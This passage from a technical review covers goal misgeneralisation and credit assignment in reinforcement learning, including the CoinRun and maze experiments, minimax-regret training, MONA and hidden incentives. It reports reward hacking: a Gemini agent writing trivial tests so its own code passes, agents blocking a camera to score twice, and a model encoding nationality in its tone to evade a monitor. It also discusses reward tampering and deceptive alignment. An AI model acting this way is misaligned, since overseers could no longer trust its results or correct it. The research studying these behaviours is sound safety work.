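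Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, either because they use simpler features or because they are denser, meaning they occur more often. For example, food is a denser goal than having descendants. Their prediction about density draws on earlier simulations of the best reward for limited agents, and they did not test it separately.

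An agent rewarded only for chests receives nothing extra when keys are frequent, so the prediction needs a mechanism. A critic could provide one, since each key that raises the agent's expected future reward produces a positive TD error. But one-step TD learning spreads value backwards from the reward, so value reaches the chest before the key. More frequent feedback from keys therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to value them first.

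Density is also a poor explanation for the keys and chests experiment. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, and opening a chest used up one key. The agent could therefore open no more chests than it had collected keys, and if it used every key, it collected keys and opened chests equally often. It may matter more that keys were scarce and some chests were always left over.

Agents also learn proxies when the reward follows the proxy and the intended goal at the same time, so delay is not necessary for an agent to learn an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. In training, colour and shape had belonged to the same object, so the reward followed both at the same moment and equally often.

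*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a summer-school discussion, suggests that training tends to produce simpler goals because they constrain fewer of the network's parameters. In a space with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a plane of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to find a solution on the plane. The write-up presents this as a guess and reports no experiment of its own. A reader suggested in a comment that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions. If so, delay could still have an effect, because it changes how soon each part of a task produces a usable signal.

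### Reward as reinforcement

In the policy update rule, the reward appears only inside the credit Ψ_t. The rule does not require the network to represent the reward or aim at it. Some researchers conclude that trained agents do not, in general, try to maximise reward. In their view, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and this process produces the agent's values.

Shard theory is a research programme that builds on this idea. A shard is a computation that a situation activates and that then steers behaviour. The overview *Shard Theory* describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue by chance. The brain's reward circuits cannot isolate the computations responsible, so they might strengthen everything that was active in the last thirty seconds, except whatever was also running just before then. The baby would come to value many things this way, including bright red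 discs as well as sweetness. Eventually, every proxy that he can represent and that brings a little extra reward would gain some influence over his behaviour.

On this account, values normally form through imprecise credit assignment, though the overview also expects further training to correct much of the imprecision. Random twitches that happened before the reward get some credit, but they do not reliably lead to more reward, so they survive as isolated tics at most. The proxies that last are those that helped in training. This weakens the case for misplaced credit as a separate cause of wrong objectives, since a proxy that reliably helps would earn some credit even under an exact method.

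The overview offers human behaviour as evidence. Many people know that heroin would strongly activate the brain's reward circuits, yet few take it all the time, which would be hard to explain if people simply maximised reward. According to shard theory, their existing values lead them to avoid an experience that would strengthen a competing value. The example is suggestive, but an agent that maximised reward over a lifetime might also avoid heroin, because addiction could greatly reduce its later reward.

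Whether reward becomes the agent's target also depends on the algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that combines a model trained to predict the base objective with a built-in search for actions that score highly on it. Such a system aims at predicted reward, although the model's predictions may be wrong in new situations. Prior training can matter too. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning has a concept of reward before its own reinforcement learning begins, so that later training can strengthen computations that involve the concept.

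The same tension arises in theories of natural agents. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx contrasts the demand that reward be simple enough to correspond to an innate update signal with the demand that it be what the agent tries to achieve. A signal can meet the first demand without meeting the second.

*Shard Theory* admits that the programme has no good account of how people get better at credit assignment over a lifetime, and that it will probably fail. It proposes testing the theory by predicting an agent's values in advance from its reinforcement schedule. A successful prediction would be much better evidence than an explanation of known behaviour.

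### Accurate credit and tampering with the reward

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers a hypothetical agent modelled on the brain. It plans using a learned model of the world, and a critic evaluates the plans. TD learning keeps adjusting the critic to predict reward more accurately, which creates a dilemma. If the critic becomes perfectly accurate, it will assign a high value to a plan for tampering with the reward, because the plan would produce a lot of reward. If the critic remains inaccurate, the agent's motivations differ from the reward, a mismatch researchers call inner misalignment.

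The 2025 essay recasts this as a choice between too much and too little sculpting of the agent's desires, which Byrnes leaves unresolved. With too much, the desires fit the reward so closely that the agent exploits the reward's flaws. For instance, if human feedback is part of the reward, the agent might force people to give positive feedback. The designer could instead stop updating the desires at some point, but then they would depend on the order of the agent's earlier experiences. The agent would also have to apply its existing concepts to situations unlike any it had met.

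An agent that understood its training might also limit its own updates by avoiding situations that would change what it wants. Byrnes compares this to his own decision never to smoke, because he does not want to become addicted. This is useful if the agent's desires are good, but if they are bad, the agent would be avoiding the experiences that any credit assignment method would need to correct them.

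Despite this dilemma, an inaccurate critic is not always harmful. Designers want the agent's motivations to match their intentions, which the reward only approximates. A critic that undervalues tampering predicts reward less accurately but is closer to what they want. Byrnes's interest in selective updating fits this point. He suggests that people learn compassion mainly when others are physically present, and that the brain pauses this learning at other times so that they do not unlearn it when alone.

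The tampering half of the dilemma also assumes that the agent can conceive of tampering and that the critic can correctly evaluate a plan to do it. An agent that can only move in four directions through a maze has no way to tamper. Still, the argument shows a limit of better credit assignment. Better credit assignment brings the agent's values closer to the reward, which helps only where the reward matches what the designer wanted.

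### From reinforced behaviour to a goal

All these arguments include an inference from the behaviour that training reinforced to what the agent now values. When the agent gets positive credit for turning left towards a key, left turns become more likely in that state. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, nothing else would change. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the tendency may extend to other keys and other mazes. How far it extends depends on the network and the variety of its training, as well as the credit.

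Even a tendency that appears in many situations may not be a goal. *Shard Theory* describes a simple shard as a circuit that responds to a particular input with a routine sequence of actions, and says that such a shard is not well described as a planner. A researcher could look for something more goal-like by blocking the agent's usual routes to a key. An agent that pursues keys will find another route instead of getting stuck in a fixed routine.

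An agent that values keys for their own sake will also keep pursuing them after they stop being useful. To test this, the researcher could remove every chest from the maze while the agent watches, without training it further. An agent that plans and wants keys only for opening chests should lose interest in them. If the agent keeps pursuing keys, it may value them for their own sake, or it may be following an outdated estimate that more training would correct, as in the maze with the rusted locks.

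If the agent's parameters no longer change, however, nothing corrects the estimate. An agent that does not plan will then keep collecting useless keys for as long as it runs. An observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether it treats keys as an end or has an outdated estimate of their value as a means. The difference matters to people who rely on the agent only if they can resume training.

Whole-episode returns are unbiased, so misplaced credit disappears in the limit of enough varied experience. Real training stops well before that limit, and the errors from discounting and imperfect critics can persist. Even unbiased credit only raises the expected reward in the training mazes, so if pursuing keys and pursuing chests earn the same reward there, it does not favour either.

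A capable planner might instead make up for crude credit assignment by working out what really causes the reward. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system could work out which actions the base objective favours while keeping a different objective, which they call deceptive alignment. Better understanding can even make behaviour worse. One of their hypothetical robots wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. It stops cleaning when it learns that the dirt still exists.

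The cause of the reward is also ambiguous. The agent picks up the key and opens the chest, a line of code adds a point, and the number stored in memory changes, all as part of the same causal chain. A planner could understand the whole chain perfectly and still pursue any one of these events as its goal.

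## Experiments in games and simulations: agents that pursue a stand-in for the reward

The clearest examples of agents that pursue something other than the reward come from simple video games and mazes, where a researcher can move a coin or add keys and watch what a trained agent does. To show that delayed or sparse rewards produced such an agent, an experiment would have to vary only the delay or sparsity.

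### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is an arcade-style game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps across 100,000 automatically generated levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent mostly ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

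The training levels varied a great deal, but in all of them running right earned the same reward as going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. They measured failure by how often an agent reached the end of a level without the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Even an agent that ignored the coin would sometimes run into it, so they also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Agents trained without random coins missed it less often than that, so the coin had at least some influence on them.

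Placing the coin at random changes which behaviour earns the reward, but not the size of the reward, the discount factor or the method of assigning credit. The coin is often closer to the start in these levels, but they are only 2% of the total, so they cannot change the average delay much. Underdetermination predicts the improvement. Misplaced credit could also be compatible with it, because a credit method that detects the difference would correct itself once running right stopped earning the reward.

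In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. One possible reason is that a mouse loses very little reward in training if it heads for the corner and then looks around for the cheese.

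### What the critic learned

The agents in these games learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that uses a critic. The policy, which Langosco and colleagues call the actor, shares an image-processing network with the critic. The critic's estimates determine much of the actor's credit, so it matters whether the critic had learned to assign value to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been. The actor ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The researchers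 conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, which they call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The critic attached the value to the wall although the coin causes the reward, but a more exact method of credit assignment could not have separated the two, because every training level had a coin at its end. A critic that valued the coin would have made the same predictions in every training level as one that valued the wall, and so would have given the actor the same credit. There was a separate ambiguity in how the actor generalised from the moves that the critic had credited.

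The critic's error would matter more if training continued in the new levels. Suppose the critic estimates 9.5 points in front of the permeable wall and 7 points beyond it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, stepping through the wall gives a temporal-difference error of 0.999 × 7 − 9.5, or about −2.5. Training would therefore push the actor back towards the wall, where there may be no coin, until enough unrewarded visits had lowered the critic's estimate.

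Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch between actor and critic could lead to goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true values.

### Keys that open nothing

The experimenters trained the keys and chests agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with the ratio reversed. Half of the keys were now useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the episode while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour as routine but do not give a failure rate.

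Collecting surplus keys only slightly reduces the agent's return if it still opens the chest. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a later chest by about 5%. Chasing the keys in the inventory is a much more serious failure, because the agent gives up chests for keys it cannot reach. It is also better evidence that keys had become something like a goal, since no fixed routine that went to the inventory would have earned reward in the training mazes.

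This experiment cannot test the idea that agents favour denser proxies, because the experimenters never varied the timing or frequency of the reward for a chest. They changed only the ratio of keys to chests, and they did so after training. The training mazes contained no useless keys, which is enough to explain why the agent never learned to leave one behind.

### Choosing a reward for a learner with little time

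The idea that denser goals have an advantage draws on research into a different question, namely which reward a designer should give a learner with limited experience. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) placed the question in an evolutionary context. Evolution selects animals by their reproductive success, but an animal can find other things rewarding, such as food. Hungry-Thirsty, one of the simulated worlds from this research, is a small area divided by walls, with several sites that may hold food or water.

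In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues developed this into a framework for finding the optimal reward, accompanied by two computational experiments. The agent learns from its reward, and a separate measure tracks its evolutionary success. The best reward is the one whose learners score highest on that separate measure across a range of environments. Langosco and colleagues summarise the main lesson as being that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy for it.

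The length of an agent's life should matter because a longer life gives it more chances to open a chest by accident. Suppose again that an untrained agent opens a chest in one episode out of 1,000. If it lives for 100 episodes, it has only about a 10% chance of opening a chest by accident, and without doing so it has nothing to learn from. A small reward for each key would give it something to learn from almost immediately. If it lives for 5,000 episodes, its chance of opening a chest by accident is over 99%. It then needs the reward for keys much less, and that reward may only encourage it to collect more keys than it can use.

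Any wrong objective the agent learns comes from a substitute reward. Comparing different rewards cannot show whether the rarity of a single, unchanged reward would cause an agent to learn the wrong objective.

### Right answers by the wrong procedure

A reward for the final result can also fail to distinguish a sound procedure from a lucky one. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) studied a system that answers questions about tables by writing short programs. The system receives a reward of 1 if the program returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. In their example, the question is which nation won the most silver medals, and the answer is the USA, which also won the most gold medals and is ranked first. A program that looks up the most gold medals or the top rank therefore earns the same reward as one that looks up the most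 silver medals, although it would give the wrong answer for many other tables.

The credit in this example is correct because the program about gold medals produced the right answer. But a single score for the answer contains no information about how the system found it.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of such accidental successes in a simple maze, seven squares by seven, with 14 deadly traps and a goal in one of the corners. The agent cannot see the maze. It receives a list of directions in reverse order, and earns 1 if it reaches the goal in time. To keep exploration from affecting the result, the experimenters gave every agent a store of successful routes to learn from. For one agent, the store held only routes that followed the directions. For the others, they added a fixed number of routes that reached the goal in some other way. All the agents succeeded in about 100% of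 the training mazes, but their results in 300 new mazes differed:

| Routes in the store | Reward | Success in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct routes only | Success or failure | 92.6% |
| Accidental successes added | Success or failure | 69.8% |
| Accidental successes added | Extra reward found by Bayesian optimisation | 72.3% |
| Accidental successes added | Extra reward found by MeRL | 74.5% |

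MeRL, short for meta reward learning, is their main remedy. It replaces the reward for success with a learned score:

$$R_\phi(a \mid x, y) = \phi^\top f(a, x)\, R(a \mid x, y)$$

Here x is the question or list of directions, a is the agent's attempt, and y is the information needed to check it, such as the correct answer. R is the original reward of 0 or 1, so failed attempts still earn nothing. The function f lists features of the attempt that experts have chosen, such as the length of a program, and φ gives each feature a weight. The method doesn't need demonstrations of the right procedure. At each step, it updates the policy using the learned score, then adjusts φ so that the updated policy would succeed more often on a separate set of validation problems. Because lucky procedures tend to fail on new problems, weights that favour sound procedures should lead to better validation results.

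In the maze, MeRL recovered 4.7 of the 22.8 percentage points lost to accidental successes, or about a fifth. The full system improved accuracy from 42.9% to 44.1% on WikiTableQuestions and from 72.4% to 74.8% on WikiSQL, two standard sets of questions about tables. Part of this gain came from a broader search for successful programs. The learned reward added 0.8 points on the first set and 0.6 on the second. It came to give higher scores to shorter programs and to programs that matched more of the names in the question.

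The maze experiment is well controlled, but it varied the number of accidental successes and kept the original reward equally sparse for all the agents. The agent with only correct routes learned well from that reward. Sparsity contributed indirectly, because a reward for each correct step would have exposed the accidental successes. More evidence can also expose them without making the reward more frequent. Agarwal and colleagues note that the problem is less serious when a program has to be consistent with several examples at once, since a program that is right by luck on one is less likely to pass them all.

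The result also gives little evidence about the agents' goals, because an agent counts as failing if it does not reach the corner, whether it got lost or competently followed some other rule. The accidental successes clearly made the agents generalise worse, but not necessarily by teaching them a different objective.

### Training where the agent falls short

In CoinRun, a small number of informative levels was enough to teach the agent about the coin. A designer who does not know which proxy the agent might learn cannot easily choose such levels by hand. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find them automatically. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. To find these levels, they use regret, which is the difference between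 the best possible return and the return that the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In this formula, θ is a level, R is the true goal, and V is the expected return. During training, a second program called the adversary selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent tries to minimise its regret on them. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of them.

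Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about ordinary training and another about this method. Both theorems assume that training only gets within a small distance ε of the best possible result. The theorem about ordinary training also assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. If α is at most ε, there is always a policy that comes within ε of the best result in training but pursues the proxy after deployment. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, scoring zero on all of them lowers a policy's average return by at most 0.01. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not that training will produce it.

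For minimax regret, they prove that any policy within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best return on the true goal, whatever mixture of levels it meets later. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this has regret of at most ε on the worst mixture of levels, and therefore on every other mixture. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters. It also requires training levels that distinguish the true goal from the stand-in, with correct rewards in those levels.

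The experiments used three small mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In Cheese in the Corner the proxy is the corner, and in Cheese on a Dish it is the dish on which the cheese usually lies. The usual levels of Keys and Chests have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents were competent. They did well on the usual levels, and on the distinguishing levels they still reached the corner or the dish, or gathered too many keys.

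One version of the adversary stores high-regret levels and replays them. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to the stored ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every version prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training still failed. When the experimenters gave ACCEL the exact maximum return for each level, it worked well in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

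When distinguishing levels were very rare, the weaker versions of the method failed because they seldom or never found one to replay. When the training distribution contained none, even ACCEL could succeed only by changing an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the maximum return from the best score so far. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the estimate was probably too low, which made regret look small and led the adversary to pass over the levels the agent needed. Rare success therefore contributed to the wrong objective by distorting the choice of training levels. But the distinguishing levels had more keys as well as fewer chests, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

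Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that selected the levels where the agent earned least. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of the usual levels. The resulting agents did badly everywhere, including on the usual levels, and showed no sign of competently pursuing a proxy. The researchers think this is probably because the agents never received any reward to learn from.

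### Would a longer delay change the goal?

Both sets of game experiments used a discount factor of 0.999 and a λ of 0.95 throughout. With these settings, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value, but most of the direct credit comes from temporal-difference errors within about 20 steps. Distant rewards could therefore have caused errors in credit assignment, but neither study changed the delay or compared the agents' credit with exact credit.

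The best evidence for underdetermination comes from a further test in Cheese on a Dish. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids. In the main experiment, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of dish grids. With only one, even ordinary training usually led the agent to the cheese when few levels were distinguishing. Adding copies of the dish grid made the agent much more likely to pursue the dish. The reward, its timing and the credit calculation stayed the same, so the learned objective changed because the network could detect the proxy more easily. The extra copies might also have led the critic to attach value to the dish, but only because the cheese and the dish were nearly always in the same place.

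Even when only one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, pursuing the cheese earned slightly more than pursuing the dish, so the agent could in principle learn to pursue the cheese. At that share, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal after 200 million steps, but longer training gradually corrected it. With even fewer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were not enough to match most of the regret-based methods.

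Delay could plausibly matter in such cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret longer training as reducing ε, the distance from the best possible result. A long delay makes learning slower and noisier, so it should leave ε larger after the same amount of training. By their theorem on ordinary training, a policy that pursues the proxy could then pass as good enough even with a larger share of distinguishing levels. Delay could have this effect just by making the small advantage of the cheese harder to detect, even if it directed no credit to the dish.

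An experiment could test this by making the mouse wait 0, 20 or 100 steps between taking the cheese and receiving its point, with the same levels in each case. The discount factor would have to compensate for the wait, so that the point was worth the same at the moment the mouse took the cheese, whatever the delay. The researcher would measure what share of distinguishing levels each agent needed to learn the right goal. The agents would have to train until they did equally well on the usual levels, because otherwise the agent with the longest delay might simply be the least trained. If the required share still rose with the delay, the delay would have affected which goal the agent learned as well as how long it took to learn.

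Sparsity needs a separate test. One option is to reward only one success in ten, chosen at random, and make that reward ten times as large. This would keep the expected reward and the delay the same but make the reward noisier, so a control group of agents would need equally noisy rewards after every success.

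## Experiments that change how far back credit reaches

An experimenter can change how far back credit for a reward reaches without changing when the reward arrives. If credit reaches back only one step, an action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limited credit to one step and found that certain unwanted strategies disappeared. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, started with learners that already had this limit and found that selecting among them could extend the reach of credit. Neither group varied the delay itself, but their experiments come closer to a direct test of its effects than the coin and cheese games do.

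### An overseer's forecast in place of the critic's

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that picks, in each state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_t, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] \right)$$

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. It drops the second term and puts an approval score r^A in its place:

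$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \right)$$

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model, and can take as long as it needs, but must not look at what the action eventually led to. With a policy gradient method, the experimenter only has to split each episode into one-step episodes before the update, so that each action gets credit only for its own reward and approval.

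An agent trained under either rule can take actions whose benefits come later. A critic learns its forecast from rewards the agent obtained, including any obtained in ways nobody foresaw, while the overseer's forecast covers only what the overseer expects. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone.

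### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In their coding task, the agent was a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. It received a short Python problem, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program to solve it. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The reward for the tests had a tenth of that reward's weight. Since the model could already solve most problems of this kind, the experimenters told it to behave like a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

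Suppose the agent writes ten thorough tests, then a program of 150 characters that passes eight of them. The program earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the agent instead writes one easy test ten times, a program of 40 characters might pass them all and earn 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Both sets of tests are correct, so they can earn the same reward at the first step. Under ordinary training, the easy tests also get credit for the extra 0.42 at the second step. Under MONA they don't, so training doesn't favour them over the thorough ones.

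Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems, using the same rewards, and kept another 500 problems for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the agents with ordinary training exploited the reward heavily. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agents earned more reward in training, but the MONA agents did better on separate high-quality tests. The paper shows this gap in graphs but gives no figures. Agents of both kinds had tried the easy tests during training, so the MONA agents did not avoid them merely because they had never tried them.

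Ordinary training assigned credit correctly, because easy tests did lead to a higher reward for the program. The reward itself was flawed, because the designers wanted programs that solve the problem but rewarded programs that pass the agent's own tests. This is a substitute reward, one of the three routes to a wrong objective. The flaw was already there, and letting credit reach back one more step allowed the agent to learn a strategy that exploits it.

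This experiment shows which strategy the agent learned, but the agent's goal could still be easy tests, a high pass rate or short code. A researcher could learn more about the goal by giving the trained agent difficult tests written by someone else, or by letting it delete tests.

### A camera and two boxes

For longer sequences of actions, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 grid in which the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in, but if the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, it can push both in. Each box adds 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes therefore earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the intended behaviour always earns less than 1.

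To imitate an overseer, the experimenters calculated the value of every state under a policy that performs the task as intended, and used those values as approval. They then varied the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent optimised its reward. With a horizon of one step, as in MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, blocking became more common. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, the agent learned to do it only at longer horizons.

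The same contrast appeared when they trained neural networks with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that they released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether agents avoid the hack only because approval steers their exploration elsewhere. They started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. Because the agent was already using the hack when training began, better exploration cannot explain the change.

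A longer horizon does not always produce more reward or more hacking. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first half of a hack because that half looks good on its own. They therefore claim that MONA removes an incentive to hack, but do not prove that it prevents hacking.

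### Selection can lengthen a short reach

Krueger and colleagues studied systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users, or by turning them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. If the recommender learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation, it should behave as if it had no incentive to change its users, even though the incentive exists. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden.

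They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action. It receives no other input, and its rewards are as follows:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so a learner with a discount factor above 0.5 would gain by cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should always defect. They wanted it to defect, as a sign that it was ignoring its influence on the future. Learners trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, almost always defected.

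The experimenters then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% at regular intervals, and adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the discount factor of 0 stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often came to cooperate more than they defected.

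Selection favours cooperation because it compares learners whose earlier actions have already had their effects. A learner that has cooperated twice receives 0 on the second step, while one that has defected twice receives −½. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though each act of cooperation lowered its immediate reward. This happened even when selection took place after every step, because a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before. As a check, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection procedure with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

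The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, another learner collects the benefit, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

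Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. There, showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who were not interested in the top article became less likely to return. Adding selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Swapping did not noticeably reduce this shift. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become less alike and come to need different recommendations.

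Together with the MONA experiments, these results suggest that extending credit further back lets systems learn multi-step strategies, whether or not the designer wants them. They also suggest that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee a short reach, because a designer who keeps the best of many trained systems may select for effects that no single update was based on.

### A case of misplaced credit

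Selection credited cooperation correctly, because cooperating does raise later reward. But one of Krueger and colleagues' control experiments had no selection and still produced cooperation, through an error in credit assignment. The learner used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. It chose the action with the higher estimate, except for one time in ten, when it chose at random.

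If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates for the two actions therefore mix the effect of the current action with the effect of the previous one. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close together at about −0.07, and the learner cooperated most of the time. The same behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

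The learner failed only when it started with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and a first state that falsely showed it had just cooperated. Without these, it always learned to defect. Choosing between two actions is also too simple a behaviour to count as pursuing a goal. But the reward was exact and the correct action under a discount factor of 0 was clear, and misplaced credit still kept the learner from choosing it.

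The basic REINFORCE result also bears on delay if the designer's aim is different. Suppose the designer wanted the highest total reward but still set the discount factor to 0. The learner would then settle on defection and lose half a point at every step compared with constant cooperation. A delay of one step would be enough to cause this, because the cost of defecting would arrive just beyond the reach of credit. (Experiments that vary the discount factor with human reward examine a related problem.)

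### What a short reach costs

The most obvious objection to MONA is that it sacrifices performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. The same problem arises in everyday tasks such as sending an email, whose usefulness may become clear only when a reply arrives. Ordinary training can carry credit for the reply back to the email, while a MONA overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

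Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will usually earn less measured reward. They intend it for tasks where high measured reward may not mean good performance, as in the coding task, and for future systems whose plans people cannot check. In 2025 they thought it was probably unnecessary for current systems and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

MONA also depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval is exactly the future value under the best policy, MONA provably finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. If it is the future value under an expert's policy, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert. These results assume perfect optimisation and exact values. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task when the approval contained random noise. Because the experimenters knew what the hack was, they could still find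 a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. A designer who didn't know the hack would have to choose a horizon conservatively.

Checking what happens next in order to improve the approval can bring the hack back. In another task, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided from its summary alone whether to grant the loan. The experimenters had invented data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, although a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under MONA, it did not. The experimenters then based the approval on the decision that a second, unchanging model made after reading the summary, and the first model again learned to convey nationality. Each update still covered only one step,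 but the approval now carried information about the outcome back to that step.

Heath tested a more realistic substitute for exact approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained two classifiers on sample episodes to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran most settings only once, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may be due more to poor learning than to safe approval.

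## Case reports: intermediate rewards added to sparse tasks

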